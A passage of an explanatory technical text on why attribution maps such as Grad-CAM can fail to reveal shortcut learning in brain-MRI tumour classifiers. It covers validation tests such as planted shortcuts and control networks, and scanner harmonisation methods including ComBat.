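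Suppose one feature map responds only to tumours, with a value of 4 at the tumour and 0 elsewhere, and the network multiplies it by a weight that depends on the overall look of the image. If that weight is 0.9 for scanner A's images and 0.2 for scanner B's, the same tumour gives 3.6 on A and 0.8 on B. If the network's threshold for classifying an image as "tumour" is 2, it detects the tumour on A and misses it on B. A Grad-CAM map made from the weighted feature map highlights only the tumour in both cases, and the two maps are identical after each is rescaled to its own range.

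This network uses the tumour. On scanner A, it would label a healthy brain correctly because the feature map would be zero. But its answer also depends on the scanner, so even if a map proved that a network used the tumour, the network could still be using a shortcut.

### Cues inside the tumour

Some shortcuts lie in the tumour itself, which is where the map should highlight. In an earlier example, a tumour had a rescaled brightness of 0.75 in a properly timed scan and 0.60 in one taken too soon after the contrast injection. Suppose one hospital supplies most of the gliomas and waits long enough, while another supplies most of the meningiomas and scans too early. A network could then separate the two types fairly well by checking whether the tumour is brighter than 0.68.

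The map for this network would lie entirely on the tumour. The network's answer would change if testers covered the tumour but not if they blanked the background. The network would still fail at a hospital that timed its meningioma scans properly. To expose the shortcut, testers would have to change the tumour's brightness while keeping its shape and position, or compare tumours of the same type scanned at different delays.

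Texture can cause the same problem. If one collection's images are heavily compressed, the tumours in them look slightly blocky. A network could learn to associate that texture with the tumour type most common in the collection, and its map would still cover the tumour.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, argue that training methods that push a network to ignore everything outside an expert's outline cannot be relied on to remove a misleading cue inside the outline. Similarly, a map that stays within the outline does not rule out such a cue.

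A map also doesn't show which property of the highlighted area the network used. Gupta and Gupta's map of a meningioma highlights a well-defined mass near the skull, and they suggest that the network has learned shape and boundaries instead of overall texture. A network that relied on the texture of the mass could produce the same map. To distinguish between these explanations, testers could blur the inside of the tumour while keeping its edge sharp, then blur the edge while leaving the inside unchanged.

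### Positions that come from the choice of slice

In the Figshare collection, radiologists chose the slices after consulting the diagnosis, so the level of a slice is linked to the type of tumour. This link is especially hard to separate from the disease for pituitary tumours, because the structures that reveal the level, such as the bony hollow and the arteries beside it, lie right next to the tumour.

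A network could learn that images showing this part of the skull base are usually labelled "pituitary tumour". Its map would then centre on the bony hollow, like the one that Das and colleagues present as evidence of meaningful learning. The map would also look right to a radiologist, because pituitary tumours grow there.

To tell the difference, testers can give the network a tumour-free slice through the same level and compute the map for the pituitary class. If the score is high and the map highlights the same place, the network is responding to the location and not to the tumour. Figshare has no tumour-free slices, and slices from another collection would add differences in scanner and image preparation, so testers would ideally use full examinations of healthy people and patients from one hospital.

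A network could make a similar mistake with gliomas and meningiomas. If the selected meningioma slices usually show a mass against the skull, the network may learn to treat anything bright beside the skull as a sign of meningioma. It could then label a glioma near the brain's surface as a meningioma, and the map would still be centred on the glioma.

### What coarse grids and display settings hide

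Das and colleagues describe their pituitary map as focused "precisely" on the bony hollow. But an EfficientNetB3 reduces a 224-pixel image to a 7 × 7 grid before Grad-CAM is applied. A full Figshare slice is about 250 mm wide, so each cell would cover a square roughly 36 mm wide, while the bony hollow is only about a centimetre across. When software enlarges the grid by blending neighbouring values, the brightest point can still fall on only 49 positions. The map can show that the evidence is near the centre of the skull base, but it cannot separate the pituitary gland from the arteries, nerves and bone around it.

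Gupta and Monga enlarge an 8 × 8 map to 299 × 299 pixels, which turns 64 values into more than 89,000. They acknowledge that this limits how precisely the map can locate anything.

A cell can also reflect a wider area of the picture than its position suggests. A convolutional network applies many layers of filters, and each layer widens the area that can influence a cell. By the last layer, a cell at the tumour's position can contain information from the skull or the edge of the picture. Grad-CAM displays that information at the cell's position, even if it came from elsewhere.

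Scaling can then remove the visible trace of a cue that covers the whole image. In the scanner example, gradient times input gives 0.011 on the tumour and 0.005 elsewhere. Rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 turns these into

$$\frac{0.011 - 0.005}{0.011 - 0.005} = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.005 - 0.005}{0.011 - 0.005} = 0$$

The finished picture is a perfect outline of the tumour on an empty background. Before rescaling, the other 96 pixels accounted for 0.48 of the 0.524 total, or 92%.

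Applying a threshold can also leave only the tumour visible. Gupta and Monga's web application shows doctors a fourth panel with only the strongest part of the map. In the scanner example, hiding every value below half the maximum would put the cut-off at 0.0055, and all the pixels outside the tumour would be hidden because their value is 0.005. Publishing separate totals of the original values inside and outside the tumour would avoid this problem.

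### Chosen examples and maps that fit any explanation

Das and colleagues show four maps, all from images that their network classified correctly. They show none for its 150 errors, which include 30 gliomas labelled "no tumour". If the maps for those missed gliomas were also centred on the tumour, a map's position would be little help to a doctor deciding whether to trust the network's answer.

Three tumour images would be too few even if someone had picked them at random. If a share $q$ of all maps lie off the tumour, the chance that three random maps all lie on it is $(1-q)^3$, which stays above 5% until $q$ reaches 63%. Three maps on the tumour are therefore compatible with a network that misses it in most of its maps.

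Authors rarely say how they chose their example maps, and selecting them further weakens the evidence. Suppose only a quarter of a network's maps peak on the tumour. An author who looks through ten images of a class has a $1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 94\%$ chance of finding at least one map that does. Choosing the images at random before computing any maps, then publishing all the resulting maps, would remove this problem.

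Maps for tumour-free images have no tumour to highlight, so authors have to interpret them differently. Das and colleagues, Gupta and Gupta, and Gupta and Monga all describe diffuse maps for these images and link them to the absence of a tumour. Gupta and Gupta also take the diffuse map as a sign that the network does not rely on artefacts.

A network that recognised Br35H by its sharpness or noise would also produce a diffuse map, because those cues cover the whole image. In the scanner example, a brighter image makes "no tumour" less likely, so every pixel counts against that answer. Grad-CAM replaces negative values with zero, so its map for "no tumour" would be blank for every image. A reader could think the blank map means the model detected no sign of a tumour, when the model had only measured brightness.

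Maps that highlight the tumour can be interpreted just as flexibly. Gupta and Gupta's glioma map covers irregular tissue, which they call consistent with the network's confusion of gliomas and meningiomas. Their pituitary map is compact, which they call consistent with high accuracy. Both maps lie on the tumour, but the researchers use one to explain errors and the other to explain success. A map would test an interpretation only if the researchers had stated beforehand which map would count against it.

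### When a map does expose a shortcut

The best argument for using attribution maps is that they have revealed real shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Viviano and colleagues trained networks to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, using data in which most of the diseased patients came from one hospital system. The maps for these networks put more weight on the shoulders than the maps for networks trained without that link between disease and hospital.

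*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* is an example from brain MRI. Its maps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation and averaged over test scans, highlighted the outline that skull removal leaves around the brain. The outline lies directly beside the grey matter, so the maps alone could not show which of the two the network used. The stronger evidence is that networks trained on black-and-white copies of the scans, made with the highest brightness threshold, were as accurate as networks trained on the full skull-stripped scans.

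In all these cases the cue had a place of its own. Bayes' rule shows why that matters. Let $T$ mean that a network relies on the tumour, $S$ that it relies on a particular shortcut, and $M$ that its map lies on the tumour. Then

$$\frac{P(T \mid M)}{P(S \mid M)} = \frac{P(M \mid T)}{P(M \mid S)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(S)}$$

Suppose both explanations are equally likely at first, and 90% of networks that rely on the tumour produce a map that highlights it (all percentages here are invented). If the suspected shortcut is a text label in the corner, perhaps only 10% of the networks using it would produce such a map, so seeing one raises the probability of $T$ from 50% to 90%. If the suspected shortcut is the look of the scanner, the figure might be 80%, and the same map raises the probability only to 53%. One map can therefore be good evidence against a text label and almost worthless against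 a scanner cue. The formula ignores networks that use both the tumour and the shortcut.

A map can miss a visible cue even when the cue is away from the tumour. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) recommends checking for such a cue with images that contain it, and computing the map for the class that the cue predicts. For example, to check whether a network associates hospital labels with meningioma, a tester needs images with the label and a map of the meningioma score. A map for glioma could miss the label completely.

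A single example per class can easily fail the first requirement. Rotated copies of images may have empty corners, but at most 11% of the meningioma images in the Kaggle composite could have them. Even if a network has learned to use these corners, a randomly chosen meningioma image has at least an 89% chance of not having them.

A map can also miss the cue the model relies on because the explanation method cannot mark it. Integrated gradients with a black baseline image assigns zero to every black pixel, so it cannot highlight a black corner or margin, even when the model relies on it heavily. Grad-CAM can highlight these areas only if its grid is fine enough to separate the margin from the head.

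Finally, somebody has to recognise the cue as a problem, and a slightly early contrast injection is harder to notice than a text label. Researchers disagree about how much maps help when nobody knows what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues found the methods they tested ineffective for unknown cues, while *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect them.

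A map that lies off the tumour is a good reason to investigate, though it does not prove that there is a shortcut. Swelling, displaced tissue and the skull beside a meningioma are all legitimate evidence. Asare measured how much of each network's Grad-CAM map fell within the outer 10% of the image, using 40 test images:

| Network | Map in the outer 10% | Map inside the brain mask | Accuracy lost on BDNeuro-MRI (points) |
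|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 32.9% | 51.7% | 0.3 |
| DINOv2-L | 41.5% | 40.4% | 2.0 |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 35.2% | 49.8% | 17.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 3.9% | 91.6% | 1.9 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.5% | 98.8% | 2.6 |
| Swin-V2-S | 0.8% | 96.6% | 8.5 |

If the measured strip is a tenth of the image's width on each side, it covers 36% of the picture, and a completely even map would put 36% of its total there. That would make the first three networks' maps weaker evidence of heavy reliance on the border than they seem. The maps also didn't show which networks would fail. ViT-L/16 had a third of its map in the border and lost almost no accuracy. Swin-V2-S had nearly all of its map inside the brain mask but had the second-largest loss. It also scored well above chance with the brain blanked out, so it can use evidence from an area where its maps show almost nothing.

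## Checking whether an attribution map is evidence

Asare's border measurements did not show which networks would fail, but other maps might do better. To check a map before relying on it, developers can compare it with an expert's outline of the tumour, randomise the network's weights, add noise to the image, or try other attribution methods. The strongest check is to plant a known shortcut and see whether the map reveals it.

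### Overlap with expert outlines

The pointing game counts how often the highest value in a map falls inside the expert outline. A second measure, energy in the mask, is the share of the map's total that lies inside the outline:

$$E = \frac{\sum_i A_i M_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

Here $A_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$, and $M_i$ is 1 inside the tumour outline and 0 outside. A uniform map scores the fraction of the image inside the outline, so that fraction is the chance level.

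Asare's 165 outlined test images all come from Figshare, and chance averages 1.6% on them. Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny had the best pointing-game rate, at 25.5% (42 images). For the methods that use feature maps, energy in the mask ranged from 0.25 to 6.2 times chance. Asare concludes that the maps localised tumours poorly.

Coarse grids explain some of the misses. ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny's 7 × 7 grid allows only 49 peak positions, and a round tumour of average size would contain one of them about 80% of the time, so even an ideal map would miss about 20% of the time. A random point would hit the tumour in 1.6% of images, so a hit rate of 25.5% is about 16 times the chance rate.

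Results on a third measure in the study, intersection over union (IoU), are better than they look. IoU takes the fifth of the image with the highest map values and divides its overlap with the tumour by the total area the two cover. An average tumour covers 1.6% of the image, so even if that fifth contains all of it, the IoU is only 1.6/20 = 0.08. EfficientNetV2-M scored 0.076 with Grad-CAM, so the highest fifth of its maps must have included over 90% of the tumour area. Its maps were usually high around the tumour, although they peaked on it in only 14% of images.

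Chance is also a lenient standard because it is calculated over the whole image, including the black background. If the head fills half the image, a map spread evenly over the head scores twice the chance level without distinguishing the tumour from the rest of the brain. Integrated gradients with a black baseline, which gives black pixels no attribution, scored 1.4 to 2.6 times chance. Testers should therefore also calculate chance from the area of the head alone.

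A classifier that relies on a shortcut can still get a perfect score. The invented classifier that measures only average brightness gets a perfect score in the pointing game, and 8.4% of its map's energy falls inside the mask, 2.1 times the share expected by chance. Rescaling the map to the range 0 to 1, as Asare did before scoring, would raise that share to 100%, or 25 times chance.

A low score is just as ambiguous. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that people may call a map bad when it correctly highlights a shortcut, because they expected to see something else. Likewise, if a network uses the edge of the image, an accurate map should have an overlap score close to zero.

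Huang and colleagues used a different measure on BRISC2025, the pixel AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen tumour pixel has a higher map value than a randomly chosen pixel from elsewhere. They computed Grad-CAM on a 16 × 16 grid for 821 tumour slices that their network had classified correctly:

| Tumour | Pixel AUC of the map | 95% interval | Dice score of the network's own outline |
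|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma | 0.750 | 0.724–0.775 | 0.716 |
| Meningioma | 0.554 | 0.521–0.588 | 0.850 |
| Pituitary | 0.705 | 0.679–0.731 | 0.804 |

The same network also outlines tumours, so the last column can give its Dice score. This is twice the area shared by the network's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two outlined areas. The network outlined meningiomas best, so it must have had information about where they were, but its classification maps barely distinguished them from the rest of the image. Either it relied more on other areas when classifying the tumour, or Grad-CAM failed to show that it used the tumour.

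The background also inflates these AUCs. If half of the pixels outside the tumour belong to the head, a map that marks the head evenly has an AUC of 0.75, about the same as the glioma maps. Huang and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish which part of the image caused the network's decision.

### Randomising the weights and adding noise

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, cites early work showing that some attribution methods can produce much the same map whatever the network's weights or training labels. To check whether a map depends on the weights, testers replace those in the last layer with random numbers, then do the same for progressively earlier layers, and compare the new maps with the original.

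Asare did this with Grad-CAM on 20 images. Spearman correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed ones. The last two columns of the table come from a separate test on 40 images, in which Asare left the weights alone and changed the image slightly:

| Network | Last layer random | Last stage or block also random | Most layers random | Noise added | Image mirrored |
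|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-M | −0.70 | −0.01 | −0.19 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 0.55 | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Swin-V2-S | 0.43 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| ViT-L/16 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| DINOv2-L | −0.35 | −0.24 | −0.31 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Once the deeper layers were random, no correlation was above 0.19, so the maps passed. However, EfficientNetV2-M's correlation of −0.70 means that the new map ranked the pixels in roughly the reverse order, so it still had much of the original pattern. Random weights in the last layer can reverse the sign of the evidence while the feature maps stay the same. The size of the correlation therefore matters as well as its sign.

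A map must pass this test to count as evidence, because a map that stays the same when the weights are randomised cannot show what the network learned. But a map can also pass when the network has learned a shortcut, since the shortcut is stored in the weights too. For example, the brightness classifier's weights are all 0.01, and replacing them with random numbers would turn its map into speckle. The map would therefore pass, even though the classifier only measures the scanner. MedSigLIP-448's maps also passed, and this network lost 17.8 points on BDNeuro-MRI.

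Asare's noise test typically changed a pixel by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most maps hardly changed, but the correlation between MedSigLIP-448's maps before and after adding the noise was only 0.59. Its map has 32 × 32 values, more than any other network's, and finer maps may be more sensitive to noise. The network's output may also have changed, in which case a good map should change with it. Testers should therefore record the class probabilities before and after adding the noise.

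Stable maps can still be misleading. Noise of 0.02 changes the brightness classifier's map by about 0.0002 per pixel, far too little to hide the 0.006 difference between the tumour and its surroundings. Swin-V2-S had some of the most stable maps but the second-largest external loss.

### Agreement between methods

If several methods highlight the same place, the result is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. Asare's methods often disagreed. The table gives energy in the mask as a multiple of chance:

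| Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | EigenCAM | Integrated gradients | LIME | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-M | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Swin-V2-S | 3.4 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| ViT-L/16 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| DINOv2-L | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

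The first three methods cover all 165 images, integrated gradients and occlusion cover 40, and LIME covers 20. The largest disagreement remains when the methods are compared on the same 40 images, where DINOv2-L had 1.3% of its Grad-CAM energy inside the tumour but 8.5% of its occlusion energy. An author who published maps from only one of these two methods could conclude that DINOv2-L ignores tumours or that it does not, depending on the method.

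Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence when they rely on the same information. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and EigenCAM score almost the same for EfficientNetV2-M, but all three combine the same feature maps, and EigenCAM doesn't use the predicted class. Agreement between Grad-CAM and occlusion would be stronger evidence.

Testers can try to settle a disagreement with a deletion test. They remove the highest-scoring areas of each map first and record how quickly the class probability falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* lists several choices that affect the result:

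- the size of the areas removed
- what replaces them
- whether testers track the predicted class or the true one

Filling removed patches with a fixed value can distort the comparison because the altered images no longer resemble real ones. For vision transformers, the paper recommends stopping the network from attending to the removed patches instead of filling them. A deletion test also favours occlusion maps if both use the same patches and filling, because occlusion has already measured the effect of removing each patch.

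### Map scores and external accuracy

A map score would be useful if it helped developers choose networks that work on new data. Grad-CAM energy near the image border did not do this for Asare's six networks, where it was almost unrelated to the external loss (Spearman correlation −0.09).

The direction of the correlation between energy inside the tumour and the loss depends on the attribution method. With Grad-CAM++ it is −0.60, so networks whose maps put more energy on the tumour tended to lose less. It is also negative with Grad-CAM (−0.43), EigenCAM (−0.26) and occlusion (−0.26), but positive with integrated gradients (+0.26) and LIME (+0.37). None of these correlations is statistically significant, because with only six networks a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 in either direction.

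These comparisons do not show whether the losses came from shortcuts. Nearly all the outlined images have a copy in the training data or come from a patient who appears there, and only 6 of the 165 belong to the clean subset. The maps therefore mostly show how the networks handled familiar images, not the unfamiliar ones on which the losses occurred.

### Planting a known shortcut

Planting a shortcut solves this problem because testers then know what the network relies on. Adebayo and colleagues did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. After training, they added the same cue to new images from other classes and measured the share for which the network changed its prediction to the cue's class. They treated a network as relying on the cue if this share was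 above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for every cue.

They tested four methods based on gradients, including integrated gradients. To score the maps, they used structural similarity, on which two identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. The table compares the maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag:

| Images | Network relies on the tag | Network does not rely on it |
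|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dog photographs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the network did not. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient map matched the ideal map slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). All four methods performed poorly with the blurred background, even when the network depended on the blur. Of the three cues, the blur is the most similar to a difference between scanners.

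The team also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog classifier. Participants who knew about possible spurious cues gave a faulty network a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with gradient-based maps. The median fell to 2 only with a method that tests for a concept the user names, such as the tag. None of the explanations led uninformed participants to reject the faulty network conclusively.

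Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion about some methods in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and added one of three cues (a tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction) to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images. The test images contained the cue in the same proportions, so accuracy did not reveal that the networks relied on it, and AUC rose to almost 1 when every positive image had the cue.

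To make sure the cue affected the prediction, Sun and colleagues evaluated maps only for images whose predicted class changed when they added it. They measured how much of the cue lay in the top tenth of the map, and how much the map changed when the cue appeared. SHAP was the best of the five methods that work on an ordinary network. It detected the tag very well but the vertical lines poorly, probably because the patches it removes could cover a small tag completely but not a long line. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method, highlighted the cue about equally whether or not the training data had linked it to the disease.

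Attri-Net, a network that makes its diagnosis directly from its own maps, gave the most balanced results. Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking ordinary networks. Their results do not contradict those of Adebayo and colleagues, who did not test SHAP. All three cues in the chest X-rays had a visible location that the researchers already knew, so the study provides little evidence about cues spread over the whole image.

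### Control networks

Later work gives a reason for the false alarms. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in three versions of the same data. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was unrelated to the class. The third had no watermarks.

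| Training data | AUC, watermark linked to class | AUC, watermark unrelated to class | AUC, no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark linked to class | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark unrelated to class | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first network's AUC fell by 0.13 when the watermark was no longer linked to the class, so it had clearly used the watermark. Yet five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two forms of relevance propagation, highlighted the watermark for all three networks. The presence of a watermark in the image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the maps gave that area, while whether the training data had linked the watermark to the class explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which contains no trained network.

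The third network's maps may have been partly right. Its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when watermarks appeared, so the watermarks affected its output even though it had not learned them as a shortcut. The second network is the better control because its AUC hardly changed but its maps still highlighted the watermark. Clark and colleagues ignored whether importance was positive or negative, which may have hidden some differences. They also did not test Grad-CAM or occlusion.

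Their result matters for tumours because a contrast agent can give a tumour a bright, sharply defined rim, which a map may highlight simply because it stands out. Developers can check this by training a second network to recognise the scanner from images of a single tumour type. If the second network's maps also centre on the tumour, then a map centred there is weak evidence that the first network is diagnosing the tumour.

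A planted-shortcut test for a tumour classifier should include a control network as well:

1. Choose a cue that resembles the suspected one, such as slight blurring for a scanner difference.
2. Train one network on data in which most images of one class have the cue.
3. Train another on data in which the same share of every class has it.
4. Add the cue to new images and confirm that it changes the first network's answers much more than the second's.
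5. Compute both networks' maps for these images and compare them.

If the maps look alike, the method cannot reveal that cue, so a normal-looking map from the developer's real classifier is not evidence that the classifier ignores it. If the maps differ consistently, the developer can look for the same difference in the real classifier's maps. By repeating the test with several networks, the developer can also measure how often a network that uses the cue still produces a map centred on the tumour. That rate can replace the invented 80% for a scanner cue in the earlier Bayes calculation.

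### Comparing maps across a whole dataset

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that compares the network under test with two control networks, one trained for the same task on balanced data and one trained to recognise the suspected attribute. The method divides each network's attribution maps into regions, ranks the regions by importance and takes each region's median rank over all test images. It then checks whether the tested network ranks the regions similarly to the attribute network.

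All three networks may rank a region highly just because it stands out. The method therefore also uses a partial correlation, which removes what the tested network and the attribute network both share with the balanced one. If $r_{TA}$ is the correlation between the tested and attribute networks, and $r_{TB}$ and $r_{AB}$ are their correlations with the balanced network, the standard formula is

$$r_{TA \cdot B} = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}}$$

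With invented values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.58, so much of the similarity remains. If $r_{TA}$ were 0.3 instead of 0.7, the result would be zero, and the balanced network would account for all of the similarity.

Achara and colleagues tested the method on photographs, chest X-rays and brain MRI scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. For the brain scans, the suspected attribute was sex, which people cannot reliably identify from the images. The correlations varied with how strongly the training data linked the attribute to the diagnosis, and they distinguished local cues from diffuse ones.

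A tumour study could use the scanner or source dataset as the attribute, but it would need enough images of every class from each source to train the balanced network. The Kaggle composite has too few tumour-free images from outside Br35H to do this well. The result would also still be only a correlation between locations in the image. If the scanner changes the texture of the tumour, the disease and the scanner could both make the same region important.

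Two other methods look for patterns across many images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up attribution within labelled parts of each image, and found reliance on a shortcut that barely affected accuracy. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) groups images by the importance of features inside the network. This separated out chest X-rays with a brightness artefact, which an analysis of the network's individual concepts missed. Information from inside a network may therefore reveal a cue that has no particular location, even if a heatmap misses it.

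### Relevance maps and black-and-white scans

Attribution maps can be more useful when researchers combine them with altered images, as Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues did in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*. They used 990 T1-weighted scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people, matched by age and sex. All scans came from 3-tesla machines, and no person's scans appeared in both the training and test sets.

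The team aligned the scans to a standard brain and prepared eight versions, with or without the skull and with grey values or in pure black and white. For the black-and-white versions, they used three brightness thresholds, each a percentage of the typical brightness of white matter. They trained the same small network up to 30 times on each version, with different splits and starting weights. Average accuracies were:

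| Version of the scan | Skull left in | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grey values | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, threshold 13.75% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, threshold 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, threshold 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Removing the skull raised accuracy by about 10 points for scans with grey values. Converting these skull-stripped scans to black and white made little further difference. Of 600 comparisons with the networks trained on skull-stripped grey scans, 120 remained significant after correction, but only 13 of those involved the skull-stripped black-and-white versions.

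Most of the evidence in the maps lay at the boundary of the brain tissue. Maps from the skull-stripped black-and-white versions correlated with maps from the skull-stripped grey scans at 0.51 to 0.58, compared with 0.08 to 0.23 for the versions that kept the skull. The most relevant areas still overlapped little, with an IoU of only 0.15 to 0.17.

The black-and-white scans showed that shape was enough to reach almost the same accuracy, which the maps alone could not establish. But at the higher thresholds these scans contain the fluid-filled ventricles as well as the outer contour, so they could not show which part of the shape mattered. The maps helped to distinguish between those areas. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on brain contours introduced by skull removal.

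That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. Each version had its own networks, so the results show that a network can succeed with shape alone, but they don't show that the networks trained on grey scans ignored everything else. Networks trained on black-and-white scans with the skull left in also reached 78.0% at the highest threshold, so skull removal was not the only source of useful shape information.

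The cue also partly reflects real disease, because Alzheimer's shrinks the brain, and Tinauer and colleagues call brain volume a well-established feature. A more direct test would keep the networks trained on grey scans and slightly move or smooth the edge left by skull removal, without changing the tissue inside. If the diagnoses changed, the networks would be relying on the edge itself, not only on the shrinkage it outlines.

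## Reducing scanner dependence and testing at a new hospital

Developers who find that a classifier depends on the scanner can change the training data, the images or the training procedure. They should first collect training data for every class from every source. If each hospital supplies the same mix of diagnoses, recognising the hospital no longer helps a network predict the diagnosis.

Public collections rarely let developers balance tumour and tumour-free images within each source. In the training folder of the Kaggle composite, Asare traced 1,229 tumour-free images and 87 tumour images to Br35H, and 187 tumour-free images and 445 tumour images to SARTAJ. The other images all show tumours. Keeping equal numbers of tumour and tumour-free images from each source would leave 548 of the 5,616 images (2 × 87 from Br35H and 2 × 187 from SARTAJ). Developers could keep all the Br35H images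 and give the tumour images more weight, but each would then count about 14 times as much as a tumour-free image, and some of the tumour labels are in doubt.

Balanced data can make correction for site differences unnecessary, at least for hospitals that contributed to the training data. Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, detected dementia or mild cognitive impairment from brain measurements taken at two sites. When each site had equal numbers of patients and healthy people, pooling the data without correction gave an AUC of 0.71. None of the four correction methods tested improved on this by more than 0.003. The test scans came from the same two sites, so the result does not show whether correction would help at a third.

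### Normalising intensities

The cheapest change to the images is to put their brightness on a common scale. A common method, z-scoring, subtracts the average brightness $\mu$ of the brain and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$x' = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The tumour itself affects the mean and standard deviation used to normalise a slice. Suppose healthy tissue has a value of 0.3 and the tumour 0.9. If the tumour fills 4% of the brain in a slice, its normalised value is 4.9, but if it fills 20%, that value is only 2.0. Dividing instead by the typical value of healthy white matter, here 0.3, gives the tumour 3.0 in both slices. However, software then has to find white matter reliably, which is hard in a slice near the base of the skull.

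Normalisation takes little computing time and needs no new scans, so it is worth trying early. But it cannot remove all scanner-specific information from the images, as the site-recognition experiment by Souza and colleagues showed.

### ComBat

Harmonisation uses data from several scanners to estimate and remove the differences between them. The most widely used method, ComBat, works on measurements, such as the volume of a brain region or one number in an embedding. Jodoin, Edde and colleagues (2025), in *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI*, set out its model. For person $j$ at site $i$, the measurement is

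$$y_{ij} = \alpha + \mathbf{x}_{ij}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\beta} + \gamma_i + \delta_i\,\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a baseline value, $\mathbf{x}_{ij}$ holds known facts such as age and sex, and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ holds their effects. The site adds a shift $\gamma_i$ and stretches the individual variation $\varepsilon_{ij}$ by a factor $\delta_i$. In its simplest form, the correction removes the shift and the stretch:

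$$y'_{ij} = \frac{y_{ij} - \alpha - \mathbf{x}_{ij}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\beta} - \gamma_i}{\delta_i} + \alpha + \mathbf{x}_{ij}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\beta}$$

If the expected value for someone's age and sex is 10, and the site has a shift of 2 and a stretch of 1.5, then a measurement of 15 becomes (15 − 10 − 2)/1.5 + 10 = 12. The full method also moves each estimated shift towards the site's average shift over all measurements, which makes the estimates more stable when a site has few scans.

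Jodoin and colleagues tested how much data ComBat needs by altering measurements from healthy people to imitate a second site. ComBat worked reasonably well with 16 to 32 people from that site, and its error approached the minimum at 64. It worked best when their ages spanned at least 40 years. ComBat assumes that age has the same effect on the measurement at every site, and it aligned the groups badly when the effect differed.

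When a hospital joins later, refitting ComBat on all the data changes the corrected values for every earlier site. Jodoin and colleagues avoid this by aligning each site separately with one fixed reference dataset.

At one site with 100 healthy people and 52 patients with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment, they also estimated the correction twice, once from the healthy people alone and once from everyone. The patients still stood out from the reference group after the first correction, but the second moved them into the normal range. Developers of a tumour classifier would therefore need healthy scans from every scanner, and the Figshare dataset has none.

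*Distributed Harmonization* (2024) reports that a classifier was less accurate at telling 18 brain-imaging sites apart after ComBat. This check is useful, but it cannot show that information about the disease survived, because replacing every measurement with zero would also hide the site.

### When all healthy scans come from one scanner

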